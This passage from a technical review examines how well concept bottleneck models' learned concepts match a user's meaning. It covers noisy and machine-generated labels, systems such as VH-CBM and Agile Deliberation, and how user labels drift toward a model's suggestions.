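to the loss. This is smallest at δ = −1, where the first candidate is closer by the full margin. With 99 people on one side and one on the other, the best δ would be the same. A user in the minority gets a model that contradicts her as firmly as if nobody had shared her view.

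The formula does not require pooling judgments from several people. The typical crowdworker finished the 50-question survey on butterflies and moths in 3 minutes and 22 seconds. At that pace, one person could judge all 4,000 triplets in about four and a half hours, though x-rays would take longer.

Posada-Moreno and Trimpe (2024), in *Closing the Loop with Concept Regularization*, turned a single person's feedback into a penalty. Their method extracts visual concepts from a trained network, has the user specify how important each one should be, and retrains the network with an added loss term that penalizes sensitivity to image regions containing unwanted concepts. They tested it on photographs of metal castings to which they had added a red mark as a false clue. Retraining lowered the importance of the mark from 0.44 to 0.10 and of the halo around it from 1.00 to 0, while the importance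 of real defects rose from 0.81 to 1.00. These results are preliminary and come from the best settings the researchers tried. The user's feedback determined which concepts should affect the prediction but did not change what any of them meant.

### What wrong labels do

The concept loss trains g to match the developer's labels, including wrong ones. To measure the effect of wrong labels, Park and colleagues flipped each concept label in the bird data with a fixed probability. With independent training, downstream accuracy fell from 74.3% to 57.7% when they flipped 10% of the labels, and to 4.0% when they flipped 40%.

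The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts, which lost more accuracy than average. With 20% of labels flipped, the model predicted these concepts correctly 66% of the time and the others 99% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all among this 23%.

Correcting the concepts by hand only partly repaired such a model. With clean training labels, replacing every concept value with the true one raised downstream accuracy to 99.8%. With 40% of labels flipped, accuracy after the same correction was only 53.1%, because f had also learned from the wrong labels.

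Label errors lowered concept accuracy much more under joint training. With clean labels, concept accuracy was 92.4% for joint training and 96.5% for independent training. With 40% of labels flipped, it was 57.3% and 85.4%, though the jointly trained model still identified the species 50.1% of the time. Only about a fifth of the labels in this dataset are positive, so answering "no" every time would score about 80%. Park and colleagues conclude that the joint loss gives up concept fidelity as the labels get worse. The formula predicts this, but their figures may exaggerate the effect. With 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped, the joint model's concept accuracy was 85.9%, 78.4%, 67.6% and 57.3%. A model that copied the flipped labels exactly would score 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, and so would a perfect model scored against flipped labels. Part of the drop could therefore come from the model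 copying label errors or from scoring it against flipped labels.

The researchers propose two fixes. The first, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for model weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights shift slightly, which makes the model less likely to fit individual wrong labels. In the second, a person corrects the concepts the model is least certain about. With 20% of labels flipped, ten corrections of randomly chosen concepts raised downstream accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%. Sharpness-aware training followed by ten corrections of the least certain concepts raised it to 85.1%.

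These repairs work for random mistakes, which produce conflicting labels and so leave the model uncertain. They don't catch a difference in meaning between the annotators and the user. If every annotator counts lorazepam as a sign of anxiety and the user doesn't, the labels still agree with one another and the model is confident. More labels from the same annotators would only reinforce the annotators' meaning.

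### Labels from language models

Many developers now get concept labels from a language model. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to annotate each species using the list of bird attributes. They report that its annotations agreed with the human ones 21.8% of the time. A model trained on ChatGPT's annotations identified the species correctly 68.5% of the time, compared with 74.3% for one trained on the human annotations.

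The 21.8% figure probably measures overlap among the attributes marked as present. It can hardly be the share of all yes-or-no answers that matched, because answering "no" every time would match about 80% of them. Park and colleagues call the human labels expert annotations, but they came from crowdworkers without expertise in birds. So the result shows a large disagreement between two sources, and either could be worse for a particular user. She could not have told from the small loss in downstream accuracy that the concepts had changed so much.

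Results are better when the language model can read the case it is labelling. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) describes ChatGPT as "surprisingly proficient" at identifying concepts in text. In the bird test, by contrast, ChatGPT had to describe whole species without seeing the photographs. The 2023 paper's prompts also include three examples that people labelled, one as positive, one as negative and one as unknown. Such examples are also an easy way to convey one user's meaning, if she chooses and labels them herself.

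*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) introduced LF-CBM, one of the best-known methods of this kind. LF-CBM gets its concepts from the language model GPT-3 and its concept scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image and a text match. The paper warns that automatically generated concept lists may lack domain knowledge, and says the original bottleneck model is a better choice for medical datasets with specialist concept labels.

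Machine labels can also be used for concepts that a machine found. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) names features inside a trained network. Because each name is "only a hypothesis" about what the feature does, a model then labels up to 1,000 images per concept according to whether the named property is present. The final concept is trained on these labels, so it follows the labelling model's reading of the name, which may differ from both the original feature and the user's reading.

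### Correcting machine labels with a few expert ones

VH-CBM (Debole et al., 2026) combines the two sources. It assumes that a vision-language model may label individual images badly but still place similar images close together. An expert labels a few images, and the method spreads those labels to neighbouring images.

It does this with Gaussian processes, which predict a value for a new case from labelled cases nearby and also estimate how uncertain the prediction is. The influence of a labelled image on another depends on the distance between their embeddings, z and z′, which are the lists of numbers that the large model computes for them:

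K(z, z′) = α² exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

The method learns α and ρ from the data. If both are 1, two images at a distance of 0.5 have a similarity of 0.88, and two at a distance of 3 have a similarity of 0.01.

In the experiments, each method that used expert labels started with 40 labelled images and received 60 more in each of five rounds. VH-CBM used its uncertainty to choose which concepts to have labelled. The table compares F1 scores on the bird photographs and on images of skin lesions. For the skin lesions, the concepts are seven types of lesion and the task is to tell malignant from benign. CLIP and DINO are two alternative sources of embeddings, and VLG-CBM gets its labels from a vision-language model.

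| Model | Birds, concepts | Birds, prediction | Skin, concepts | Skin, prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, all labels | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Standard bottleneck, 340 images | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| LF-CBM, machine labels | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| VLG-CBM, machine labels | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
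| VH-CBM with DINO, 340 images | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

On the skin lesion images, VLG-CBM's concept scores were no better than chance (AUC 0.50), which supports the warning about specialist fields. VH-CBM matched the fully labelled bottleneck on those images with 4.8% of the labels. It was also much better calibrated than the other models, meaning its predicted probabilities were close to the actual frequencies, so a user could rely on them to decide which concept values to check.

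VH-CBM trains sequentially instead of using a weighted loss, so the main risk to a concept's meaning comes from the embeddings. If the large model gives similar embeddings to two cases that the user would separate, her label for one will spread to the other until she labels both.

These experiments again used the dataset's own labels as the "expert". If one person supplied the labels, the effort would depend heavily on the task. A dermatologist could name the type of 340 lesions in an afternoon or two, but labelling every attribute in 340 bird photographs would take about 38,000 judgements.

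### Recent losses with several terms

A concept can match its labels and still have the wrong effect on the prediction. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, train against this with a design called CCW-Net. Its loss is

L = L_task + λ_cls L_cls + λ_nec L_nec + λ_suf L_suf + λ_ind L_ind + λ_pres L_pres

L_task is the label loss and L_cls is the concept loss. The other four terms compare the model's output before and after a change to its concepts:

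- **Necessity** penalises any change in the output when a "present" version of a concept replaces an absent one.
- **Sufficiency** requires the separate effects of the present concepts to add up to the correct output.
- **Independence** requires the effects of all the concepts to add up to their combined effect.
- **Presence** requires each present concept to carry at least an equal share of the total effect.

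The paper calls this causal alignment. It concerns the link between the concepts and the output, while only L_cls addresses what the concepts mean. Causal alignment would help the clinician interpret f, because a prediction for a calm patient should not depend on "anxiety".

However, the necessity term can weaken the effect of interventions. In the earlier logistic regression, switching "anxiety" on for a calm patient adds 1.2 to the sum, so the term would penalise that weight. CCW-Net has a more flexible f, whose output can depend on a concept when it is really present but barely change when someone adds it to a different case. A clinician who switched "anxiety" on to see what would happen might then see almost no change.

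Rountree and colleagues measured what share of the total effect on the output came from concepts that were present. In a simulated aircraft task, the share was 94.5% with the four terms and 88.1% without them. An earlier design with slightly lower concept accuracy reached 50.0%, which is what an even spread over present and absent concepts would give. In a driving game, the four terms made little difference (89.8% against 87.5%). The researchers left the terms out for the bird photographs, and CCW-Net still reached 91.3%, compared with 41.6% for a standard concept bottleneck model. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the architecture, which gives absent concepts values near zero so that they contribute almost nothing.

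These effects were very sensitive to wrong labels. When the researchers corrupted 10% of the concept labels in the aircraft task, the share fell from 97.3% (a figure from a separate set of experiments) to 71.6%. Concept accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, so monitoring it alone would have missed the problem.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply a weighted concept loss to a language model with 8 billion parameters, Steerling-8B. The model predicts words partly through a library of over 33,000 named concepts. Its loss has four parts:

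L = L_LM + λ_concept L_concept + λ_rec L_rec + λ_indep L_indep

L_LM measures errors in predicting words. The last two terms train a second set of unnamed concepts to hold what the named ones leave out, without repeating them. A small remainder can also pass directly to the output, so the concepts are not a strict bottleneck.

An automatic pipeline supplied the concept labels, which state that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word. The concept loss therefore combines the model's probabilities k_t for the separate words into one for the passage:

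k_passage = 1 − Π (1 − k_t)

For three words with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. To limit leakage, the developers also replace the predicted concept values with the labelled ones during training, at every step at first and less often later.

Of the measures used to evaluate the model, known concept alignment comes closest to measuring whether a concept fits its name. Each concept has a direction in the model's internal space that makes some words more likely. A separate language model receives the concept's name, its description and the words its direction boosts most, and rates the match from 1 to 5. No term in the loss trains this match directly, but it improved as the researchers trained with more computing power. The rating is a more useful check because it isn't part of the loss, so the model can't have learned to target high ratings.

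But the judge scores a concept only from the words it promotes, not from the passages where it is active. A concept named "anxiety" that promoted "worry", "panic" and "nervous" would probably get a 5, even if it was also active in every passage about insomnia. The score also depends on how the judge interprets the name. A clinician who wanted to know whether the concept matched her own would still have to read some of the passages where it is active.

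## Fitting a concept to one person whose definition is still forming

A clinician can check a model's learned concept of "anxiety" against her own only if she knows what her own is. People often haven't defined their concept when they start. Someone who wants a program to find pictures of "gourmet tuna" can immediately reject a picture of an open tin, but may never have considered whether an expensive tuna sandwich counts.

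Since 2023, researchers at Google and several universities have published three systems for concepts like this, each of which learns to sort images by one person's concept. The concept is also the final prediction, so there is a g but no f, and accuracy on the user's own labels measures concept alignment. Users answer questions about images and descriptions instead of single features, because a pixel, unlike a billing code, means nothing to them.

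### Agile Modeling

In *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023), the user first writes short phrases for what the concept includes and excludes. For "gourmet tuna", one user gave "seared tuna" and "tuna sashimi" as positive phrases and "canned tuna" and "tuna sandwich" as negative ones. The system uses CLIP or a similar model, ALIGN, to find the 100 images closest to each phrase. The user sees 100 of these images, chosen at random and shown one at a time, and marks each as in or out of the concept. A small neural network then learns from the marks, with the images' CLIP or ALIGN embeddings as input.

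To choose the next images, the system runs this classifier on about ten million unlabelled ones and looks for those with the smallest margin:

margin(x) = |P(in | x) − P(out | x)|

An image with a 52% probability of being in the concept has a margin of 0.04 (0.52 minus 0.48), while one with a 95% probability has a margin of 0.90. In each round, the user labels 100 low-margin images and the system retrains the classifier, a method called uncertainty sampling. Five rounds bring the total to 600 labels. The whole process took 24 minutes on average, with a median of 1.7 seconds per image.

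Fourteen volunteers each received the name and a brief description of one concept, and decided the rest of the definition themselves. The volunteer assigned "stop sign" accepted only real signs in traffic, not drawings or posters.

The researchers then gave the same labelling job to crowdworkers, who read the user's instructions, which covered the difficult cases. Three workers judged each image, and the majority vote determined the label. One set of crowd models was trained on 600 labels per concept and another on 3,000. Each user labelled between 556 and 832 images for the test.

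*Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) reports average scores as the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. Precision is the share of accepted images that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's images that the model accepts.

| Source of the training labels | Seven hard concepts | Seven easy concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The user, about 600 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
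| Crowd, about 600 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Crowd, about 3,000 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

With equal numbers of labels, the user's labels produced slightly better models of both easy and hard concepts than the crowd's did, and her advantage was no larger on the hard ones. When the crowd labelled five times as many images, the models of easy concepts improved, but those of hard concepts got worse. Random mistakes tend to cancel out as labels accumulate, so the crowd probably applied the hard concepts in a consistently different way from the user, even with her instructions.

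Stretcu and colleagues conclude that the more subjective a concept is, the more the crowd's understanding of it differs from the user's. Their evidence is indirect. They counted a concept as hard if CLIP recognised it poorly from its name, which puts "astronaut" and "stop sign" in the same group as "gourmet tuna". They also compared the resulting models rather than measuring how often the crowd and the user disagreed about the same image.

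Results for individual concepts also varied a lot around the averages. For "healthy dish", the model trained on the user's labels scored 0.59, and the two trained on crowd labels scored 0.49 and 0.47. For "gourmet tuna", the model trained on the smaller crowd set did about as well as the user's (0.51 against 0.50), but the one trained on the larger set scored only 0.35. For "hand pointing", both crowd models scored higher than the user's. Each concept had only one user, so some of these differences may reflect how carefully that person labelled.

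Toubal and colleagues' system, Modeling Collaborator, automates the labelling. A language model turns the concept's description into simple questions, such as whether the food in an image is tuna. A vision-language model answers them for each image, and the language model then assigns a label. The user labels only 100 images, which are used to choose among six versions of the procedure.

The resulting models averaged 0.60 on the hard concepts, level with the users' own labels, but only because of "hand pointing", where the automatic labels gave 0.81 and the user's gave 0.50. Without that concept, the averages are 0.56 for the automatic labels, 0.58 for the smaller crowd set and 0.61 for the users' own labels.

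### From a phrase to a written definition

Both systems assume that the user's concept is clear from the start, but Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) drop that assumption in *Agile Deliberation*. They interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions from the moderators' work. Moderators typically drafted a definition and then looked for images that it didn't clearly include or exclude. For "beautiful images", one such image showed an industrial site that had become a park.

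Agile Deliberation helps a user define a concept they are still working out. It produces a written definition that the user can read and edit. A vision-language model then uses the same text to classify images.

The process begins with scoping. A language model splits a compound concept into at most three parts, joined by "and" or "or". For example, it splits "before and after achievements" into a before-and-after layout and an achievement. For each part, the language model suggests sub-concepts that may or may not belong, and the system retrieves images of them. The user includes each sub-concept in the definition, excludes it, or discards it.

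One definition of "healthy food" at this stage included healthy dishes and healthy drinks but excluded processed food, raw ingredients, and scenes where the food was not the main subject.

### Finding borderline images by meaning

The user then refines the definition over several rounds, each based on a batch of borderline images. Wang and colleagues don't use uncertainty sampling to find them, because a vision-language model can be very confident about an image that people find ambiguous, and the reverse. They look for images that the wording of the definition leaves open:

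1. A language model reads the definition and writes search queries for doubtful cases, such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings". Each query retrieves 50 to 100 images.
2. The system removes near-duplicates and groups the remaining images by visual similarity.
3. It picks a group to explore, based on what happened when the user saw earlier images from it.
4. It samples 25 images from the group. For each one, a vision-language model classifies the image, supposes that the user would disagree, and looks for an ambiguity in the definition that could explain the disagreement. If it finds a plausible one, it describes it in a sentence.
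5. The system compares these sentences and shows the user at least five images that share one ambiguity, such as how much creamy sauce a healthy dish may have.

The score for choosing a group in step 3 is

score = 0.5 × mistakes + 0.3 × comments + 0.15 × exploration + 0.05 × diversity

"Mistakes" is the share of images seen so far that the user says the classifier got wrong, and "comments" is the share she wrote a remark on. "Exploration" favours groups with many unseen images, and "diversity" measures how much her ratings vary within the group. If the classifier got three of five images wrong and she commented on two, the first two terms add up to 0.42. The system therefore keeps returning to groups where the classifier and the user disagree.

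Uncertainty sampling could also find a salad with a creamy dressing. But it would probably show the salad among unrelated images that were hard to classify, so the user would be less likely to notice that she needed a rule about cream.

### Labels, reasons and the choice of a new definition

For each borderline image, the user sees the classifier's answer and a short explanation, and marks the image as in or out of the concept. If she disagrees with the classifier, she briefly says why, for example that a salad has too much cream but a light drizzle would be fine. A language model expands her remarks into full explanations and writes five candidate definitions that take them into account.

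The system keeps the three candidates that do best on the current batch. From these, it selects the one with the highest F1 on all the labels the user has given so far:

d_(t+1) = the candidate d′ that maximises F1(f_d′, L_t)

Here d_t is the definition in round t, f_d′ is the vision-language model when it follows candidate d′, and L_t is the set of labels. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall.

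Suppose the user has marked ten images as healthy food. One candidate definition excludes all cream. A classifier following it accepts eight of the ten images and nothing else, so precision is 1, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.89. Another candidate excludes only heavy cream. A classifier following that definition accepts all ten images and one it should have rejected, for an F1 of 0.95. The system chooses the second definition and shows it to the user, who can still edit it.

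The formula treats every label as equally valid, however old it is. If she rejected a creamy salad in the first round and accepted a very similar one in the fourth, no sensible definition can match both labels. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes a method for this kind of problem. When a definition changes, the method finds the records that the change might affect and relabels those that the new definition clearly covers or excludes. It sends a selection of the others back to a person. A new rule against pizza could update many old labels automatically, while a rule about "too much" cream would require asking the user again.

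### Eighteen sessions

Nine people without professional experience in content moderation tested Agile Deliberation in 18 sessions of about 90 minutes each. Each person used it for one concept and a manual method for the other, in random order. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment.

In the manual sessions, participants searched for borderline images and rewrote the definition themselves. They could consult a detailed definition from Modeling Collaborator. With either method, they spent about 45 minutes on the definition and then labelled 200 test images.

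Wang and colleagues scored three classifiers against each participant's labels. The zero-shot classifier used only the original short description, Modeling Collaborator used a definition that a language model had expanded without the participant's help, and the third used the definition from the participant's session. The table gives each classifier's average F1.

| Concept and method | Zero-shot | Modeling Collaborator | Definition from the session |
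|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, manual | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, manual | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

Participants using Agile Deliberation improved on the zero-shot classifier's F1 by 0.11 and 0.10. Manual work raised it by 0.08 for "paid to play" but lowered it by 0.03 for "healthy food".

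The higher score in the last two rows (0.79 against 0.58) doesn't show that manual work is better. The zero-shot classifier had the same description and the same 200 images in both rows, yet it scored 0.48 with the Agile Deliberation group and 0.82 with the manual group. The difference must come almost entirely from how the two groups labelled. People in the Agile Deliberation group agreed with only about a third of the images that the classifier accepted as healthy (precision 0.33), compared with nearly three quarters in the manual group (0.73).

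A high F1 is also easier to reach when a concept is broad. A classifier that accepts every image has an F1 of 0.50 if a third of the images are in scope, and 0.86 if three quarters are. So a person with a broad definition of healthy food will see a high score even from a classifier that has learned nothing about that definition.

The same participant couldn't define one concept with both methods, because the first session would have settled the definition before the second began. Wang and colleagues therefore compare each group with its own zero-shot score. This is fairer, but a group that starts at 0.48 has much more room to improve than one that starts at 0.82. The researchers suggest that the manual group had a conventional view of healthy food, which left little to deliberate about. Modeling Collaborator's definition also lowered that group's score, without any manual work. Perhaps any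 added detail harmed a description that already fitted well.

"Paid to play" allows a better comparison because the two groups started close together, at 0.48 and 0.43. Their gains differ by only 0.03, and each average covers only about four or five people. Agile Deliberation's advantage also disappeared when Qwen models used the definitions. The manual definitions raised F1 by 0.15 on a smaller Qwen model and 0.12 on a larger one, compared with 0.06 and 0.10 for those from Agile Deliberation. For "healthy food", Agile Deliberation kept its lead on both models. Some of its benefit may therefore come from wording that suits Gemini, the model that wrote and tested the definitions.

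The study didn't test borderline retrieval separately from the automatic rewriting, so it can't show how much each contributed. The interviews suggest that retrieval helped. Participants in the manual sessions tried 7.3 searches on average and often stayed with one kind of ambiguity, such as healthy food served with fried food. With Agile Deliberation, they also considered dishes still being prepared and pictures where food wasn't the main subject. All nine participants preferred it to the manual method.

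### How people's concepts change while they label

In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) named the underlying problem "concept evolution", which is the change in a person's idea of a category as she sees more examples. In a test of how common it is, described in the slides *better machine learning through data*, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average gave the same label 81.7% of the time. A model that had learned an expert's first labels perfectly would therefore have been wrong on about 37 of the 200 pages when judged by the second set.

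Some of these changes must be slips. In *Consistency is Key* (2025), people labelling text gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks. But slips should change "yes" to "no" about as often as "no" to "yes". For six of the nine experts, the changes went in one direction more often than the other by a statistically significant margin, as they would if the person's concept had become broader or narrower.

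To address this, Kulesza and colleagues let people sort items into groups within each category and add tags. Someone labelling pictures of cats could keep cartoon cats in a separate group until she had decided whether they count as cats. The groups remind her of her earlier decisions. People labelled more consistently with this tool, and according to slides by Amershi, they preferred it.

People's standards can also change in response to a model's output. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) studied nine practitioners as they built automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known entities from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift.

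Some of the drift occurred because practitioners discovered new kinds of bad output and wanted to add criteria for them. In other cases, they adjusted an existing criterion to fit what the model was doing. Two of them began by failing any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns, which would let the model pass more often even though it hadn't improved.

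One participant gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, so consistent labels don't always show that a concept is settled. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) still treats criteria drift as a basic problem for tools that require people to state their criteria in advance.

### Did the model move, or did the user?

In the Agile Deliberation study, participants labelled the test images after spending 45 minutes looking at the classifier's answers, reading its explanations and choosing among distinctions that a language model had proposed. A high F1 could mean either that the definition had moved towards what the participant meant or that the participant had adopted the definition.

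Suggestions from a model can have a very large effect on how people apply labels. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked crowdworkers to mark the themes in 200 quotations from community conversations about health and vaccination. Some saw labels suggested by GPT-4, and a control group saw none. GPT-4's labels had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the control group's majority labels, and 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions as text.

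The meaning of individual themes appears to have shifted too. The control group found four quotations in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, and the group with suggestions found 19. Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence. Someone working on her own concept might resist more, but she might not if she is still forming it.

The zero-shot scores rule out one version of this worry, that participants simply moved towards Gemini's general idea of healthy food. The zero-shot classifier was also scored on labels from after the session, so that shift would have raised its score as well. But participants could have moved towards an idea that existed only in the session. Suppose the system suggests leaving out raw ingredients, and a participant who had never considered the matter agrees. She then rejects a basket of raw vegetables in the test.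 The definition from her session predicts this and the zero-shot classifier doesn't, so the session appears to have captured a view she already held, when the system had suggested it.

Scores tended to rise over successive rounds, but this doesn't show whether the system gradually found a fixed concept or the participant's concept changed along with the definition. All the scores depend on test labels from the end of the session, which later definitions would match better in either case.

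### A design that separates the two

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate AI-generated scientific ideas in two waves, typically about three weeks apart. Between the waves, the experimenters fitted an automatic rater to the first ratings and used it to select the ideas for the second wave. Each researcher also rated one human-written idea in both waves without being told it would return.

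If a researcher's rating of the repeated idea rose from 6 to 7, one form of the analysis subtracted 1 from all her second-wave ratings. After such corrections, the apparent improvement in the AI's ideas disappeared. The basis for these corrections is weak, though, because ratings of the repeated idea rose by only 0.44 points out of 10 on average (95% interval −0.12 to 1.01), which could be chance. The relative importance researchers gave to qualities such as originality stayed stable.

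A repeated item can reveal that a person has changed, but not whether she has moved towards the model. For that, she would need to label test images before the session, without seeing any of the system's answers, and again afterwards. The experimenters could then score both the starting classifier and the final one on both sets of labels. The numbers here are invented:

| | Labels from before the session | Labels from after the session |
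|---|---|---|
| Starting classifier | 60% | 58% |
| Final classifier | 72% | 80% |

The Agile Deliberation study reports only the equivalent of the right-hand column, which uses the user's later labels. In that column the classifier improves by 22 points, but measured against her earlier labels it improves by 12. The final classifier also agrees with her later labels 8 points more than with her earlier ones. Since the same classifier is compared with both sets, her labels must have moved toward its predictions.

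She might have labelled more carefully the second time. A control group would help check this by spending the same 45 minutes on the same borderline images, without the classifier's answers or the suggested definitions. If the control group's later labels also moved 8 points closer to the other group's classifiers, looking at the images would be enough to explain the change.

Labelling images beforehand could start to shape the concept, and participants might remember their answers. Each participant could label a random half of the images before the session and the other half afterwards. Another group could label only afterwards, to show whether the early labelling made a difference.

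Moving towards the model's definition isn't necessarily a failure. A person who had no view about raw ingredients may be glad that someone raised the question. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated a language model's answers, and some later changed their ratings because they had cooked the recipe or run the code. They had learned something about the answer, so their later ratings were probably the better guide.

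Experimenters could vary the system's suggestions at random to test whether they help people clarify their own concept or persuade them to adopt a different one. Half the participants would see a proposal to exclude "raw ingredients" from healthy food, and half would see a proposal to include them. If both halves ended up treating raw vegetables in much the same way, the system would have drawn out a view that people already held or could reach for themselves. If each half followed the proposal it had seen, the system would have supplied that part of the concept. Asking everyone to label new images a few weeks later would show whether they still agreed with that part.

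## Why alignment and accuracy are hard to tell apart

If a user's labels drift towards a model's answers, the model looks better aligned than it is. Downstream accuracy can also be misleading. It often rises with concept accuracy, but that doesn't necessarily mean a model predicts better because its concept of "anxiety" has moved closer to the clinician's. The design of an experiment can tie the two scores together, and leakage can raise downstream accuracy while the concepts get worse.

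### Concepts chosen because they predict

Lage and Doshi-Velez chose concepts that were "reasonably predictive" and also screened their seeds for predictiveness. This makes it very likely that better concepts will lead to better predictions in an experiment.

Suppose half of the patients are anxious, and f predicts "yes" exactly when "anxiety" is present. Let q be the share of patients for whom the true concept gives the right prediction, and let e be the share whose learned concept value is wrong. If those errors are random, then

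downstream accuracy = q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e

With q at 0.6, reducing e from 25% to 5% raises downstream accuracy from 55% to 59%. With q at 0.5, the concept does not help predict the outcome, so downstream accuracy stays at 50% however accurate the concept becomes. An experimenter who keeps only predictive concepts will therefore find that downstream accuracy rises with concept accuracy.

The loop strengthens this link because it proposes only codes among the 5% that help the prediction most. The link is even closer in the toy example, where the researchers calculated the outcome from the true concepts, so a method that recovered the concepts was bound to predict well. On the restaurant reviews, where the outcome was a real rating, the topic model had the lowest concept accuracy of the three concept-learning methods but the highest downstream accuracy.

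A fairer experiment would choose all the concepts before anyone looked at the outcomes, and would include some unrelated to those outcomes. Liu and colleagues did something close to this when they varied how well a simulated human's similarity judgments fitted the task.

### Better predictions from worse concepts

In their 2025 comparison, Debole and colleagues trained five kinds of image classifier and measured the predictions and the concepts separately. The classifiers differ mainly in where their concept values come from:

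- The **standard concept bottleneck model** (CBM) learns from the concept labels in the dataset.
- **LaBo** takes CLIP's score for how well an image matches a concept's description, and uses it directly as the concept value.
- **LF-CBM** trains its concept layer to reproduce scores of this kind.
- **VLG-CBM** learns from yes-or-no labels supplied by Grounding DINO, a model that finds described objects in images.
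- **Naïve**, a baseline the researchers built, learns from the yes-or-no answers of a small vision-language model, LLaVA-Phi3.

All five used the same list of concepts for each dataset. Shapes3d has 42 concepts, and the task is to tell whether a scene contains a red pill-shaped object. The other tasks are again to predict gender on CelebA and species on the bird photographs. The table shows averages over five runs. Higher is better for F1, AUC and disentanglement (DCI), and lower is better for LEAK and the oracle impurity score.

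| Dataset and model | Prediction, F1 | Concepts, AUC | LEAK | Disentanglement | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3d, CBM | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.08 |
| Shapes3d, Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Shapes3d, LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3d, LF-CBM | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Shapes3d, VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, CBM | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
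| CelebA, Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| CelebA, LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| CelebA, VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Birds, CBM | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Birds, Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Birds, LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Birds, LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
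| Birds, VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Debole and colleagues conclude that prediction performance and concept quality are not strongly correlated. On CelebA, the standard model had by far the best concepts but tied for the worst predictions. On the bird dataset, LF-CBM predicted better than VLG-CBM even though its concepts were much less accurate.

The relationship between F1 and AUC also varies across datasets. Their rank correlation, calculated from the table, is about 0.87 on Shapes3d, 0.46 on the birds and −0.67 on CelebA. With only five models per dataset, any of these correlations could be due to chance. Still, a developer who knew only the F1 scores would have ranked the concepts fairly well on Shapes3d and badly on CelebA.

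Leakage probably explains much of the CelebA result, where Naïve has a LEAK score of 0.99. The prompt template the researchers used to collect concept labels may have contributed. It names the class of the image before asking about a concept, and on CelebA the class is the person's gender. A vision-language model told that a picture shows a man can answer "no" to "wearing lipstick" without using the image. If the researchers used the template unchanged on CelebA, it leaked the class into the concept labels before training began.

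The low LEAK scores on the birds are only weak evidence that the learned concepts hold little improper information. All birds of a species share the same concept labels, so the true labels nearly identify the species by themselves. Learned concepts can hardly predict the species better than that, however much improper information they hold.

The quality of the machine labels varied greatly. Grounding DINO's labels had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90 on the birds, but a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.64 on Shapes3d. The researchers suspect that Shapes3d's computer-generated scenes were too unlike the images the labeling models were trained on.

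Downstream accuracy also depended on choices unrelated to the quality of the concepts. LaBo was the only model without an image network already trained on birds, and the researchers attribute its F1 of 0.27 to this. They tuned each model's settings to maximise F1 on the final prediction, so they would have selected a leakier version if it predicted better.

A developer could also raise downstream accuracy by adding concepts, without making any of them closer to what a user means. In their original publications, LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and LaBo used 370, 723 and at least 2,000 concepts respectively on the bird dataset, and all three predicted better than they did with the dataset's own 112. The longer lists included "a Mohs hardness of 10" and "a trackpad or mouse". Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list carries more information about the species even when the concepts are meaningless.

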